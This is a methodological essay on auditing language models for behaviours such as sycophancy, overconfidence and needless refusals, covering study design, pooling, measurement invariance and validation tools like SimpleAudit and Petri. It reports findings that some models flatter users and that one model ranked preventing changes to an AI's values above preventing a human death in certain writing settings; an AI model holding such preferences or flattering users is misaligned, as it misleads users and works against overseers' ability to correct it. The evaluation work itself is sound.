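Suppose the tax authority's auditor tests sycophancy only on medical questions and overconfidence only on legal ones. Model A scores 2 on sycophancy and 4 on overconfidence. These scores could mean that the model is overconfident but rarely flatters anyone, or that it behaves well on medical questions and badly on legal ones, regardless of which behaviour is tested.

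| Model A's score | If A differs by behaviour | If A differs by domain |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy in medicine (tested) | 2 | 2 |
| Overconfidence in law (tested) | 4 | 4 |
| Sycophancy in law (not tested) | 2 | 4 |
| Overconfidence in medicine (not tested) | 4 | 2 |

Both explanations fit the tested rows perfectly. More items of the same kind wouldn't help, because every score contains the sum of A's tendency on the dimension and its tendency in the domain, and no analysis can separate the two. Statisticians call such a design *nested*. If sycophancy and overconfidence correlate weakly across models in this design, the reason may be that the behaviours differ or that the models' knowledge of medicine and law differs. A strong correlation is more informative, since it appears despite the change of domain.

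Bosnjakovic's audit is partly of this kind, because each dimension has its own topic area. Comparisons between published studies have the same problem. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) notes that reported sycophancy varies with the topic, for example between philosophy and mathematics, but also that studies use the same label for different behaviours. If two studies differ in both topic and the behaviour measured, comparing their results can't show which difference affected the reported sycophancy.

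### Crossing dimensions with domains

A *crossed* design tests every dimension in every domain. With six dimensions, three domains and 50 items per combination, each model answers 900 items. The auditor can leave out any combinations that make little sense, as long as each pair of dimensions still shares at least one domain, and preferably more.

A design can look crossed but still have a factor nested within domain. *PARROT* (2025) tests sycophancy on 1,302 multiple-choice questions from 13 domains by adding a confident claim that a wrong option is correct. The claim is different for each domain, and in medicine the speaker is "an experienced physician with years of clinical practice". If models accept the wrong option more often in medicine than in mathematics, either the subject or the speaker could be the cause. Using each kind of speaker in several domains, or one neutral wording in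 all 13, would separate the two.

Items are also nested in domains, since a question about drug doses can't appear in law, so each domain needs many items. *Standardized Context Sensitivity Benchmark Across 25 LLM-Domain Configurations* (Laxman, 2026) measured how much models' answers depend on the earlier conversation. The average was 0.351 in medicine and 0.317 in philosophy, a significant difference. But the medical items all came from one heart attack case and the philosophical items from one discussion of consciousness, so the difference may come from those two conversations rather than the domains. The scores of the 12 models tested in both domains correlate at 0.74, which suggests that the trait carries over between them to some extent.

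### Comparing profiles within and across domains

In a crossed design, an auditor can also check whether a model's whole profile carries over from one domain to another. To interpret the correlation between the model's profiles in two domains, the auditor needs something to compare it with. These invented figures show two possible results.

| Profiles compared | Mostly the model | Mostly the domain |
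|---|---|---|
| Same model, same domain, different items | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Same model, different domains | 0.85 | 0.50 |
| Different models, same domain | 0.40 | 0.80 |

Each profile should use the same number of items, because profiles based on fewer items are noisier. The auditor should also subtract each domain's average profile before computing the three correlations, so that a shape common to all models doesn't raise all three.

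*Your LLM, Your Style* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, August 2026) compares models with themselves in this way. It varies the setting rather than the subject, using four *registers*: choosing what to do in the first person, giving everyday advice, advising on a task and carrying out a task. Each of 20 behavioural patterns, which the paper calls subdomains, has 40 two-option scenarios per register, for 3,200 in all. In one scenario on organisation, the model faces six bags of mixed groceries and either leaves them as they are or sorts them. Its score on a pattern is the share of scenarios in which it picks the option at the high end of that pattern.

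Within a register, profiles from two random halves of the scenarios correlated at 0.933 on average, or 0.963 after adjusting for the smaller number of scenarios in each half. Profiles from different registers correlated at 0.76 on average, ranging from 0.37 to 0.97. The two kinds of advice were the most alike (0.89), while first-person choices and task execution averaged 0.63. If profiles from different registers differed only by noise, their average correlation would be near 0.96, so the register does change the profile.

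On a single pattern, a model's highest and lowest register scores differed by 23.4 percentage points on average. Much of this gap is due to chance. If a model's true rate were 20% in all four registers, sampling 40 scenarios per register would still typically produce a gap of about 13 points.

The high split-half correlation also can't show that the 20 patterns are distinct. Option A is always the riskier choice and option B the more cautious one. Seven patterns are scored by how often the model picks B, and the other 13 by how often it picks A. The seven models in the steering experiments chose A in only 21.3% of cases without intervention. A model that picked A at that rate regardless of the scenario would score about 79% on the seven patterns and 21% on the other 13. Its two half-profiles would correlate at about 0.90, even though a single habit produced both. That habit could be caution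 or a preference for the letter B, and swapping the letters in half the scenarios would distinguish between them.

### What pooling does to a correlation

A correlation that treats each combination of model and domain as a separate case, as in RQEval, mixes differences between domains with differences between models. When every model appears in every domain,

r_pooled = r_between · √(b_x · b_y) + r_within · √[(1 − b_x)(1 − b_y)]

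where b_x and b_y are the shares of each dimension's variation that lie between domains, r_between is the correlation between the domain averages, and r_within is the correlation that remains after the auditor subtracts each domain's average from its scores. If half the variation in both dimensions lies between domains, pooling can have any of these effects:

| Effect of pooling | Between domains | Within domains | Pooled |
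|---|---|---|---|
| Creates a correlation | 0.80 | 0.00 | 0.40 |
| Hides one | −0.60 | 0.60 | 0.00 |
| Reverses one | −0.90 | 0.40 | −0.25 |

Pooling data across domains could reverse the relationship between needless refusals and sycophancy if medical questions provoke many needless refusals and little sycophancy, while questions about relationships do the opposite. Even if weaker models do more of both within each domain, the pooled data could suggest that models that refuse needlessly more often are less sycophantic.

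*FIGS* (2026) reports domain differences that could create a correlation between two types of failure. Eight models failed most often in conversations about family and friends, with 57% sycophantic responses and 33% failures of a second type. They failed least often on science and technology, at 30% and 11%. Pooling these domains would raise the correlation between the two failures even if a model's rate of one did not predict its rate of the other. However, the two rates don't always rise together across domains, since work and careers had one of the highest rates of sycophancy (56%) but only 13% of the second failure.

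Subtracting the domain averages removes this problem:

x′(m, s) = x(m, s) − x̄(s)

where x̄(s) is the average of all models in domain s. Every model has to appear in every domain, or else the averages will also reflect which models happened to take part.

### Coherence within each of RQEval's datasets

Şenol and colleagues concluded that coherence, the absence of contradictions between reasoning steps, was the most distinct of RQEval's six dimensions. Its pooled correlation with correctness was −0.08. They also published a table of every score by dataset, so the analysis can be repeated within datasets. The calculations below use that table but are not theirs.

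| Share of variation | Correctness | Coherence |
|---|---|---|
| Between datasets | 14% | 68% |
| Between models | 43% | 11% |
| Remainder | 43% | 21% |

The remainder is a mix of noise and differences in how models respond to particular datasets. Coherence depends mostly on the questions. Models averaged 0.73 on arithmetic and 0.75 on multiple-choice questions, but 0.89 on yes/no questions and 0.90 on the developers' own items.

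Subtracting the dataset averages changes the correlation between correctness and coherence from −0.08 to −0.22. The pooling formula shows why. The correlation between the four dataset averages is 0.11, so

r_pooled = 0.11 × √(0.14 × 0.68) − 0.22 × √(0.86 × 0.32) ≈ 0.03 − 0.12 ≈ −0.08

Most of the change comes from the second term. Coherence differs greatly between datasets, and these differences have little to do with correctness, but they spread the scores out and roughly halve the within-dataset correlation.

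| Dataset | Correlation across seven models | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 0.05 | −0.73 to 0.77 |
| Multiple choice | −0.45 | −0.90 to 0.45 |
| Yes/no | −0.61 | −0.93 to 0.26 |
| Developers' own items | −0.08 | −0.79 to 0.72 |

Seven models are too few to show that accurate models contradict themselves more on yes/no questions but not on arithmetic. With so few, a correlation has to exceed 0.75 in either direction to be significant, and a standard test gives no evidence that the four values differ (p ≈ 0.68). The combined −0.22 also weights the datasets unequally, because arithmetic supplies 55% of the within-dataset variation in correctness and the developers' own items only 2%.

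Correctness and coherence have a correlation of −0.51 across the seven models' overall scores, but this weakens to −0.24 without Phi-2, which has the lowest correctness and the highest coherence. Short responses tend to score higher on coherence, which could also produce a negative correlation if weaker models write more of them.

A weaker version of the claim about coherence still holds. Within datasets, coherence remains the dimension least correlated with the other five, with correlations still between −0.27 and −0.03, while correctness and consistency correlate at 0.93, as before. But the interval for coherence's correlation with correctness now runs from about −0.57 to 0.19, even if the 28 cases are treated as independent, so a moderate negative correlation is possible.

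The shares of variation also suggest that coherence is an unreliable score. Only 11% of its variation is between models, and about 8% would be by chance even if the models didn't differ in coherence. Under the variance-component model, a model's average coherence has a reliability of about 0.40 for new datasets, compared with 0.66 for correctness. Both figures are rough because there are only seven models, but reliability this low could by itself make coherence look distinct. The score would be of little use to a buyer choosing between models.

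### Preferences that change with the writing task

A high correlation over a varied list can also hide changes within parts of the list. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, June 2026) tested whether models' preferences and values depend on the task in which they express them. Five models made over 1.2 million choices between pairs of options, either while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video blog script, or with no stated task. These settings are domains only in the broad sense, because the task changes while the options stay the same.

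In one experiment, models compared 15 countries on questions such as which has "better vibes" or a higher life expectancy. Changing the task significantly changed the choices in 37% of 300 comparisons. For Llama 3.3 70B, which also had a rate of 37%, paraphrasing the prompt produced significant changes in 10% of comparisons and varying the temperature did so in 5%, about what chance would produce. These percentages count significant tests, so they depend on the amount of data as well as the size of the effect.

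In the other experiment, models chose between 50 outcomes, such as preventing a death, receiving money or avoiding their own shutdown. Trhlik and colleagues ranked the outcomes separately in each setting. The rankings correlated at 0.96 on average, because saving a life ranked above receiving money, and receiving money above debt, in almost every setting. Yet 61% of outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two settings. Among outcomes concerning human life, the average correlation was 0.88, and the correlation between Qwen's two most different settings was 0.42.

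Some of these changes would matter to a regulator. For six of seven world regions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing changes to an AI's values above preventing one death there when it was writing a school essay. It did so for two regions in the video script and for none in the other three settings.

The researchers also calculated exchange rates, such as how many lives in one region a model treats as equal to one life in another. For the typical pair of outcomes, the highest rate across the five settings was 2.47 times the lowest. Random error alone would put this ratio above 1, because it compares the extremes of five estimates. Any two settings typically differed by a factor of 1.55.

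Compared with their own averages, all five models leaned towards richer countries with no stated task and towards poorer ones in the video script. An audit that uses bare questions therefore tests one setting among several, perhaps an unusual one, rather than a neutral baseline.

These experiments concern a model's order of preference among countries or outcomes, so they don't show whether context changes which model scores highest. A smaller test in the same study addresses this more directly: nine models wrote texts on 100 topics in the five settings, and software scored the texts for emotions and personality traits. Agreement between the model rankings in different settings (Kendall's W) averaged 0.66, equivalent to a mean rank correlation of about 0.58. But the models' scores typically differed from the baseline by only 0.3 percentage points, so many of the changes in rank were between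 models that hardly differed.

### When scores from different domains are comparable

If a model scores 2.8 on sycophancy in health and 2.0 in tax, it seems to flatter patients more than taxpayers. That follows only if the score works the same way in both domains, a condition called *measurement invariance*. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, use a definition that Meredith published in 1993:

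F(X | ξ = y, g) = F(X | ξ = y)

where X is the observed score, ξ is the underlying trait and F is the distribution of scores. For any true level y of the trait, the scores must not depend on the group g. Sühr and colleagues are mainly concerned with tests that people and models both take, but g can equally be a domain. With a simple linear relation, the score in domain s is

X = α_s + λ_s · ξ + ε

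where α_s is the score at a trait level of zero, λ_s is the loading and ε is error. Suppose a model's true sycophancy is 1 in both domains and both loadings are 1, but α is 1.0 in tax and 1.8 in health, perhaps because the rubric counts a doctor's ordinary reassurance as flattery. The model scores 2.0 in tax and 2.8 in health with no difference in behaviour.

Equal loadings alone, called *metric invariance*, make gaps between models comparable across domains. If the loading in health were 0.5, a one-point gap in true sycophancy would appear as half a point. Comparing a model's level in health with its level in tax also requires equal values of α, which is *scalar invariance*. Comparing models within one domain requires neither kind of invariance, as long as every model has the same α and λ in that domain.

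RQEval's consistency score clearly lacks scalar invariance, because guessing alone gives 50% agreement on yes/no questions and almost none on open arithmetic. GPT-4o-mini scored 0.567 on arithmetic and 0.531 on yes/no questions. Rescaling these scores so that guessing counts as 0 and perfect agreement as 1 gives about 0.57 and 0.06. Şenol and colleagues warn against comparing the raw scores for this reason.

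Judge models can also introduce differences between subjects. In *Sycophancy is an Educational Safety Risk* (2026), a study of AI tutors, sycophancy ranged from 10.4% in biology to 17.5% in chemistry. The judges disagreed on 15.2% of economics responses and 8.6% of biology responses, so part of the variation between subjects may come from the scoring.

A score's correlations with other variables may also not hold in a new setting. In *Failure of contextual invariance in large language models*, Kumar, Flint and colleagues (2026) asked models to choose pronouns. The choices correlated with cultural gender stereotypes when the sentences stood alone, but the correlations weakened or disappeared when the researchers added a minimal context that should have made no difference. Validating a score in one setting is therefore weak evidence that it is valid in another.

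An auditor also cannot assume that a test works the same way for every model. Sühr and colleagues point out that the knowledge test MMLU has 1,763 law questions and 303 chemistry questions. Training a model on law could therefore raise its average score without making it more generally capable. If the average covered only the questions in those two subjects, a gain of 10 percentage points in law would outweigh a loss of up to 58 points in chemistry.

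Researchers disagree about how strictly to require invariance. *GYROval* (2026) describes the dispute in cross-cultural surveys. Welzel, who created a widely used index of values, rejects strict invariance as a condition for comparing countries. Meuleman and colleagues reply that violations distort the conclusions. Sokolov found that only one part of the index is invariant across countries. For an audit, how strict to be depends on the size of the violation. A shift of 0.8 in α could explain all of a 0.8 gap, but a shift of 0.1 could not.

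A formal test fits the equation separately in each domain and compares the parameters, but this requires far more models than most audits include. A more practical check is to write responses about tax and health with the same degree of flattery, have human raters confirm that they match, and see whether the judge scores them equally.

### A finding to report or an error to remove

Trhlik and colleagues argue that the setting is part of the result and that a claim about a model should name the settings it is based on. *FIGS* likewise recommends breaking results down by domain. A buyer with one use in mind needs the result for that use, just as they need the result for the prompt format they will deploy. Removing domain differences could also hide a danger. If every model flatters users more about their health, subtracting the domain average removes that shared increase from the scores, and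 a health service needs to know about it.

On the opposite view, a score called "sycophancy" suggests a tendency that shows up in many subjects, so a result that holds only for the auditor's three domains partly reflects which three they chose. In generalizability theory, this part is error. Reporting each domain separately also makes the scores less precise. If a model gives way on 20% of items, the standard error is 3.3 percentage points with 150 items but 5.7 with the 50 from a single domain. Ten models, six dimensions and three domains produce 180 separate scores, and at the usual 5% level about nine would look exceptional by chance.

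Reporting by domain is the better default, because a reader can average published domain scores but can't recover them from an average. It requires enough items in each domain and some evidence that the scoring is comparable across domains. Without that evidence, an auditor can rank models within each domain but should not say that a model is more sycophantic in one domain than in another. Subtracting domain averages is appropriate when testing whether two dimensions differ, because differences between domains confound that test, but the scores a buyer sees should keep those differences.

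## Separating a dimension from baseline behaviour

With prompt format and domain fixed, a score still includes whatever the model would have done anyway. Model B, for example, changed its answer in 30 of 100 conversations after a user objected. Whether 30 is high depends on the baseline, which can mean three things.

| Baseline | Example for Model B | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The same model without the feature under test | B changes 25 of 100 answers when the user only repeats the question | Difference score |
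| The model's general habits and capability | B knows little tax law and gives up answers easily | Control variable or general factor |
| The score expected by chance | The user names one of four options, and a model that guesses picks it a quarter of the time | Chance correction |

One remedy can't replace another. Subtracting the 25 removes instability that affects both conditions equally, but if a model that knows little tax law gives way mainly when someone contradicts it, the subtraction doesn't remove the effect of its ignorance.

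### What subtraction costs

Subtraction removes the baseline, but the difference score still contains sampling error from both conditions. Model B's two rates each have a standard error of about 4.5 percentage points. If the conversations are independent, its difference score of 5 points has a standard error of about 6.3 points and a 95% interval from about −7 to 17.

For comparisons between models, the reliability of the difference matters more. Let x and y be the scores with and without the objection, with equal variances, reliabilities ρ_xx and ρ_yy, and a correlation of r across models. Scale both to a variance of 1. If their errors are independent, the difference has a total variance of 2 − 2r, of which ρ_xx + ρ_yy − 2r is not error. Therefore

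reliability of the difference = (ρ_xx + ρ_yy − 2r) / (2 − 2r)

If the test and baseline scores each have a reliability of 0.8 and correlate at 0.6, the difference between them has a reliability of (1.6 − 1.2)/0.8 = 0.5. At a correlation of 0.7, this falls to 0.33. A good baseline condition matches the test condition in everything except the feature being tested, but that similarity raises the correlation and so makes the difference less reliable. Adding items helps, but even at a correlation of 0.6 the auditor would need four times as many to raise the reliability of the difference to 0.8.

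Low reliability here means that the difference ranks models badly, though its average can still be precise. If every model yields exactly 5 percentage points more often under pressure, a large audit will estimate that increase well, but the difference provides no basis for ranking them.

Subtraction can also make unrelated dimensions look related. If an auditor subtracts the same neutral score from both sycophancy and deference to authority, any variation in the neutral score enters both results. If the three scores are uncorrelated and have equal variances, the two differences correlate at 0.5. Using separate neutral items for each dimension removes the part of this correlation that comes from noise. An auditor testing whether dimensions are distinct should also report the correlation before subtraction.

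### Correcting for chance

If c is the score that guessing would produce and 1 is the maximum, the corrected score is

x′ = (x − c) / (1 − c)

A model that agrees with the user's suggestion on 40% of four-option questions has a corrected rate of (0.40 − 0.25)/(1 − 0.25) = 20%. When every item has the same number of options, the correction changes neither the ranking of models nor the correlations between dimensions, because it only shifts and stretches the scale. The correction matters when an auditor compares or averages tests with different guessing rates, as with RQEval's consistency scores on arithmetic and yes/no questions.

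The formula assumes that a model without knowledge picks every option equally often. A model that favours the first option would break this assumption if the user's suggestion always came first. The auditor can instead measure how often the model picks that option when no user suggests it, but this means using a difference score again, with its drawbacks.

### How much a general factor explains

The largest collections of scores that could show a general factor come from capability tests. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, analysed 4,395 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models that Hugging Face ran until 2025. The scores covered 19 sets of reasoning questions, on tasks such as detecting sarcasm and tracking shuffled objects. The average rank correlation between sets was 0.64. It fell to 0.48 after Kearns removed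 the part of each score that the number of parameters predicts, so model size explains some of the agreement between sets, but most of it remains.

Kearns argues that leaving model size out of a factor analysis makes scale look like capability. In an ordinary linear factor model, one factor accounted for 72% of the variance shared across tests. In Kearns's structured capabilities model, size influences capabilities, which in turn influence scores along an S-shaped curve that starts at the guessing rate. The two largest factors in this model accounted for 41% and 36%, and Kearns concludes that the model removes a dominant factor that was a proxy for scale.

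The results don't fully support that conclusion, because the alternative makes two changes at once. A version with the curve but without size produced almost the same factors, at 41%, 37% and 14%, so the curve, with its correction for guessing, seems to have split the dominant factor. Size also still explained 38 to 55% of the variation in each of the full model's three largest factors. Predictions for held-out tests had a lower average error than a rival method's (1.16 against 1.47), but the difference was not significant (p = 0.64). The more useful lesson for an auditor is that the apparent strength of a general factor depends partly on the scale of the scores.

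Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *AI Cartography*, used answers to individual questions from over 4,000 models on the same leaderboard, across six benchmarks. They compared six possible structures and preferred a *bifactor* model, in which each answer depends on a general factor g, a factor f_k specific to benchmark k, and error:

y = λ_g g + λ_k f_k + e

This model predicted held-out answers slightly better than a model with six unrelated factors, with an average error of 0.21 against 0.22. It had a clearer advantage in reproducing the correlations between questions, with an RMSEA (a measure of misfit where lower is better) of 0.05 against 0.09. Hardy and colleagues transcribed the RMSEA values wrongly in an earlier version, and these are the corrected figures.

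The general factor rose steeply with model size, by 1.05 for each tenfold increase in parameters. Among the specific factors, only the one for MMLU-Pro, a knowledge test, had a sizeable slope (0.52). The other slopes ranged from −0.08 to 0.13. Much of the apparent progress on a particular skill could therefore come from general improvement.

Hardy and colleagues also assigned questions to benchmarks at random and refitted the models, and the more flexible ones still fitted well. A good fit is therefore weak evidence that the labels "reasoning" or "knowledge" divide the questions correctly. An auditor who reports that six factors fit six behaviours should repeat the fit with shuffled labels.

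The evidence is weaker than the number of models suggests, because many entries are modified copies or mixtures of a few base models. The submitter's identity accounted for about 9% of the variation in scores, roughly twice as much as the model's architecture. Both analyses use the same leaderboard, so they don't independently confirm each other, and neither measured sycophancy or any similar behaviour. Still, they make a general factor a serious possible explanation wherever good behaviour requires competence, including for the agreement that Bosnjakovic found across failure dimensions.

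An auditor can test for this by measuring capability separately, for example as accuracy on the same tax questions before any user objects, and then either computing partial correlations or adding capability to the factor model. The choice of control matters because overconfidence is defined partly by accuracy, so controlling for accuracy removes part of the construct. The score without this control also matters to a buyer, since callers still get the wrong answer if Model B gives way because it doesn't know tax law.

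### Measuring temperament without capability

Another approach is to remove capability from the test before scoring. Jeong (2026), in *MTI*, describes the Model Temperament Index, which scores four tendencies from what models do:

- Reactivity is how much answers change with neutral changes of context.
- Compliance is how far a model follows others against its own default.
- Sociality is how much attention it gives to people without being asked.
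- Resilience is how well its answers hold up under overload, contradiction or false premises.

For compliance, the procedure has two stages. The first checks that the model can do what the instruction asks, such as writing exactly three sentences. Only the second stage, where the instruction or the user conflicts with the model's default, counts towards the score. A model that cannot count sentences is therefore not scored as disobedient. Jeong presents the two stages as a rule for every tendency, but specifies a capability check only for compliance.

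Two of the other scores use a same-model baseline. Sociality is the increase in words of concern when a request mentions an exhausted team, compared with the same request without that detail. Resilience is the quality of answers under stress divided by their quality without it. A ratio can be misleadingly high for a weak model, which has little quality to lose. Llama 3.1 before instruction training scored a perfect 1.00 on resisting false premises and never gave up an opinion under pressure. Jeong attributes the first result to the model lacking the cooperative disposition that makes models engage with a premise. But a model that continues text rather than answering questions may have no stable opinion to give up, which would reflect its capability rather than its disposition.

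Across nine instruction-trained models with 1.7 to 9 billion parameters, the strongest correlation between any two tendencies was −0.41. Jeong concludes that the tendencies are largely independent, but acknowledges that a correlation among nine models needs a magnitude of about 0.67 to be significant. The 95% interval around −0.41 runs from −0.84 to 0.35, so those two tendencies could be nearly the same one with the sign reversed.

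Jeong also reports no link between the index and model size, and treats this as evidence that the index measures temperament. However, the published scores give a correlation of 0.41 between sociality and size, as strong as that between any two of the tendencies. Nine models are too few to establish that the tendencies are independent of size or of each other.

The two measures of compliance, following format instructions and yielding on opinions, correlated at 0.002. Jeong calls them independent facets of compliance, but under Campbell and Fiske's first comparison they would count as measures of the same construct that do not agree with each other. Jeong notes that scores on the format test were bunched together, which also weakens a correlation.

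### Sophistication and disinhibition

A study submitted to the online forum LessWrong shows how hard it is to separate capability from behaviour when judge models rate both. Nicholas Osterbur, an independent researcher, had three judge models rate the responses of about 45 models from 1 to 10 on nine dimensions. He averaged depth and authenticity into a "sophistication" score, and transgression, aggression, tribalism and grandiosity into a "disinhibition" score. The two scores correlated at 0.46 to 0.72 in six conditions, which differed in the context added to the prompts.

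The study has little standing as a publication. As of January 2026, Osterbur was still seeking expert feedback, replication and a formal publisher. LessWrong rejected the study automatically under a rule against text written by language models or with heavy assistance from them. The rejection was not a judgement on the statistics, and Osterbur discloses the use of coding assistants.

Capability could produce the correlation without any direct link between the composites. Sophistication correlated at 0.88 with accuracy on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, and at 0.80 with ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles. Disinhibition correlated at 0.60 to 0.71 with the same benchmarks. If the composites shared only capability, their correlation would be about the product of their individual correlations with it, between 0.48 and 0.62. That is in the middle of the range Osterbur found. The benchmark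 results may cover fewer models, so this is only a rough check.

Osterbur cites the benchmark correlations as evidence that the judges didn't simply favour models like themselves. The correlations suggest that sophistication scores measure something real, but that may just be capability.

The correlations between dimensions may also come partly from the judges, who rated all nine dimensions at once. Osterbur lists this as a limitation that "may be fundamentally skewing results". A judge who found an answer bold and vivid overall could rate it higher on both depth and grandiosity. Authenticity and aggression, which belong to different composites, correlated more strongly (0.81) than grandiosity and transgression, which belong to the same one (0.57).

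Style could have the same effect even if the judges made no errors. Osterbur noticed early on that newer models hedge less and write less formally. A direct, informal answer may well read as both more authentic and more aggressive. The differences in disinhibition were also small in the plain condition, where models averaged 1.54 on the ten-point scale with a standard deviation of 0.19, so small effects of wording could account for them.

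Researchers could separate these explanations by having the judges rate one dimension at a time, which Osterbur proposes as future work. They could also test the effect of style by rewriting the same answers in a plain style before the judges rate them, and test the effect of capability by controlling for benchmark scores.

### SimpleAudit and the known contrast

All of these remedies adjust scores after an auditor has collected them. An auditor can also test whether scores change when the behaviour is known to have changed. In *When No Benchmark Exists*, Gautam, Schwall and colleagues (2026) built such a test for public bodies that must compare models in a language with no labelled safety benchmark, using Norwegian as their example.

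Their tool, SimpleAudit, uses three models. The *target* is the model under test, the *auditor model* plays the user over several turns, and the judge rates each conversation from 0, the most severe failure, to 4. For N scenarios with ratings s_i,

score = 100/(4N) × Σ s_i

so 100 is the safest result. SimpleAudit also reports the critical rate, the share of scenarios with a rating of 0, because a decent average can hide severe failures.

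Gautam and colleagues had no correct labels to check the scores against, so they set three requirements. Scores must respond to a known difference in safety, depend more on the target than on the auditor model or judge, and stabilise over repeated audits.

The known difference was between Qwen3.5 models of three sizes and versions of the same models that lack refusal behaviour. Each pair should match in capability. Every target model went through eight Norwegian scenarios ten times under each combination of auditor model and judge. The *AUROC* measures separation as the probability that a randomly chosen run of the ordinary model scores higher than a randomly chosen run of its modified version. It is 0.5 if the scores can't separate the two and 1 if the ordinary model's run always scores higher. With the two largest local auditor models and judges, the AUROC ranged from 0.89 to 1.00.

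For the second requirement, they fitted a model in which target, auditor model and judge each add to or subtract from the score, and calculated

partial η² = SS_factor / (SS_factor + SS_residual)

where SS is the sum of squares that a factor explains or that remains unexplained. The result was 0.52 for the target, 0.28 for the auditor model and 0.25 for the judge. Each value has its own denominator, so they need not add up to 1. Converted to sums of squares, the target explained about 1.5 times as much as the other two together.

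Part of the target's lead comes from the contrast between ordinary and modified models, which the analysis pools. Buyers usually choose among ordinary models. For those alone, partial η² was 0.86 for the target, 0.73 for the auditor model and 0.69 for the judge, and the target explained only about 1.2 times as much variance as the other two together. The fitted model also has no interaction terms, so if one auditor model worsens a particular target's scores more than the others', which could reverse a ranking, the effect ends up in the residual.

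Gautam and colleagues found that the choice of auditor model mattered most. A weak auditor doesn't put enough pressure on the target. A very strong one, GPT-5, pushed all the ordinary models towards failure, so their scores were too close together to distinguish them. The choice of judge mattered less for comparisons, but the smallest local judge gave a passing or low-severity rating to 44% of the cases that GPT-5 had rated critical or high, compared with about 10% for the two largest local judges.

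On the third requirement, Gautam and colleagues conclude that scores settle within about one point by ten runs, because the average distance between an ordinary model's score and its ten-run average fell from 8.3 points with one run to 0.9 with nine. This is too optimistic, because those nine runs are also in the ten-run average. Leaving out one run moves the average by exactly a ninth of that run's distance from it, so any score would show the same ninefold fall, here from 8.3 to 0.92. If the standard deviation between runs is about 11 points, as the 8.3 implies, a ten-run average for one scenario has a standard error of about 3.5 points. Averaging over many scenarios reduces the error, so ten runs may still be enough to detect the larger differences between models.

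### What passing the test allows

Gautam and colleagues claim only *instrumental validity*, meaning that scores respond to the target rather than to noise or the measuring apparatus. They don't claim that the scores measure safety in Norwegian public services. The contrast covers only refusal, and meeting the three requirements doesn't show that the scenarios include the failures that matter to a given agency, so experts in the field have to judge that.

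This restraint is justified because a much cruder instrument could pass the same tests. A program that counted refusal phrases would probably separate the ordinary models from the modified ones, and its scores would probably be stable and depend mainly on the target. But it would also rate a model that refuses every request as perfectly safe. As next steps, Gautam and colleagues propose testing deliberately bad instruments in this way and comparing scores with human judgement.

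They then used SimpleAudit to compare the Borealis and Gemma 3 model families on 36 Norwegian scenarios. Borealis scored higher at all four sizes, by 0.8 points at 1 billion parameters, 14.2 at 4 billion, 7.0 at 12 billion and 6.0 at 27 billion. The table shows Borealis minus Gemma for the largest size, in percentage points. A positive score difference and a negative critical-rate difference both favour Borealis.

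| Scenarios | Difference in score | Difference in critical rate |
|---|---|---|
| All | +6.0 | −7.5 |
| Healthcare | +8.2 | −9.0 |
| Public sector | +8.2 | −12.0 |
| Safety | +5.0 | −11.2 |
| Language | +1.6 | +3.8 |

On the language scenarios, Borealis has the better average but more critical failures. Gautam and colleagues take this as a reason to publish both measures for each category rather than a single ranking. The recommendation is sound, although the difference in critical failures is small here. The published percentages imply eight language scenarios with ten runs each, so the 3.8-point difference is three extra failures in 80 conversations. The better average also doesn't make Borealis safe, since the larger Borealis averaged 43.7 out of 100 and passed only 21.7% of the time.

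Changing the scenarios creates a new instrument under Gautam and colleagues' rules. They validated SimpleAudit on eight scenarios with Qwen models, so using the 36-scenario version on Borealis and Gemma assumes that the result carries over to the new scenarios and models. An agency could check this by rerunning the known contrast on its own scenarios.

### Whether a known contrast separates dimensions

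SimpleAudit produces one main score. The same test is less informative for an instrument with many dimensions, as applying it to Petri shows. Petri is an open-source tool from Anthropic in which an auditor model probes a target and a judge rates the transcript on 38 dimensions. Anthropic designed it to discover unexpected behaviour rather than to rank models.

Gautam and colleagues asked whether any Petri dimension would meet their three requirements, and examined three dimensions. "Concerning" met all the requirements, with an AUROC of at least 0.99 in every combination. Scores for "unprompted bizarre behaviour" depended mainly on the target, but they varied with model size and didn't reliably separate the ordinary models from the modified ones (AUROCs of 0.83, 0.39 and 0.54 at the three model sizes). The judge accounted for at least as much of the variation in "admirable" scores as the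 target did.

They then sorted all 38 dimensions by how scores differed between an ordinary model and its modified version, and between a small model and a large one.

| Response | Dimensions |
|---|---|
| Never or almost never occurred | 21 |
| Occurred, but responded to neither contrast | 3 |
| Responded to the safety contrast only | 4 |
| Responded to the size contrast only | 4 |
| Responded to both | 6 |

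Ten dimensions therefore respond to the safety contrast, but this doesn't validate them as ten separate behaviours. Suppose every score depends on a single factor F, so that x_d = λ_d F + e. If removing refusal behaviour shifts F by δ, dimension d changes by λ_d δ, and all ten dimensions move. All ten would also move if they measured separate behaviours that each depend on refusal. One contrast is not enough to distinguish these cases, however large or precise its effects are.

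Two contrasts can, because a single factor forces the effects to keep the same proportions. Suppose the tax authority's auditor adds two different instructions to a model's system prompt, with these invented effects:

| Instruction | Change in sycophancy | Change in overconfidence |
|---|---|---|
| Agree with the user where possible | +1.2 | +0.6 |
| Sound certain | +0.4 | +0.9 |

If one factor drove both scores, the ratio of the two effects would be the same in each row. It is 2.0 in the first and 0.44 in the second, so the scores reflect at least two sources of variation. The first row alone could not show this, because a single factor could produce any ratio. The effects are difference scores, so they need enough items to be precise. Scores near the end of the scale can also distort the ratio, because they cannot change as much in that direction.

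Petri's results pass a rough version of this test. Some dimensions respond to safety and not size, and others to size and not safety, so the tool picks up more than one property, but this pattern doesn't separate the safety dimensions from one another. A principal component analysis of the 14 dimensions that responded to either contrast supports the same conclusion. One component accounted for 52.7% of the variance, and four together reached 80%.

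Some of that overlap may come from the contrast. If half of a sample consists of modified models, and the modification shifts two otherwise unrelated dimensions by D standard deviations each, the dimensions correlate across the whole sample at

r = (D²/4) / (1 + D²/4)

A shift of 2 standard deviations produces a correlation of 0.50, and a shift of 4 produces 0.80. In Jeong's data, moving from the untrained to the instruction-trained Llama 3.1 changed reactivity, compliance and resilience by 0.40 to 0.50 on scales from 0 to 1, but sociality by only 0.02. Adding just the untrained model to the nine others strengthened the correlation between reactivity and resilience from −0.41 to −0.70. An auditor should therefore use modified models to test whether the scores respond, but exclude those models when correlating dimensions.
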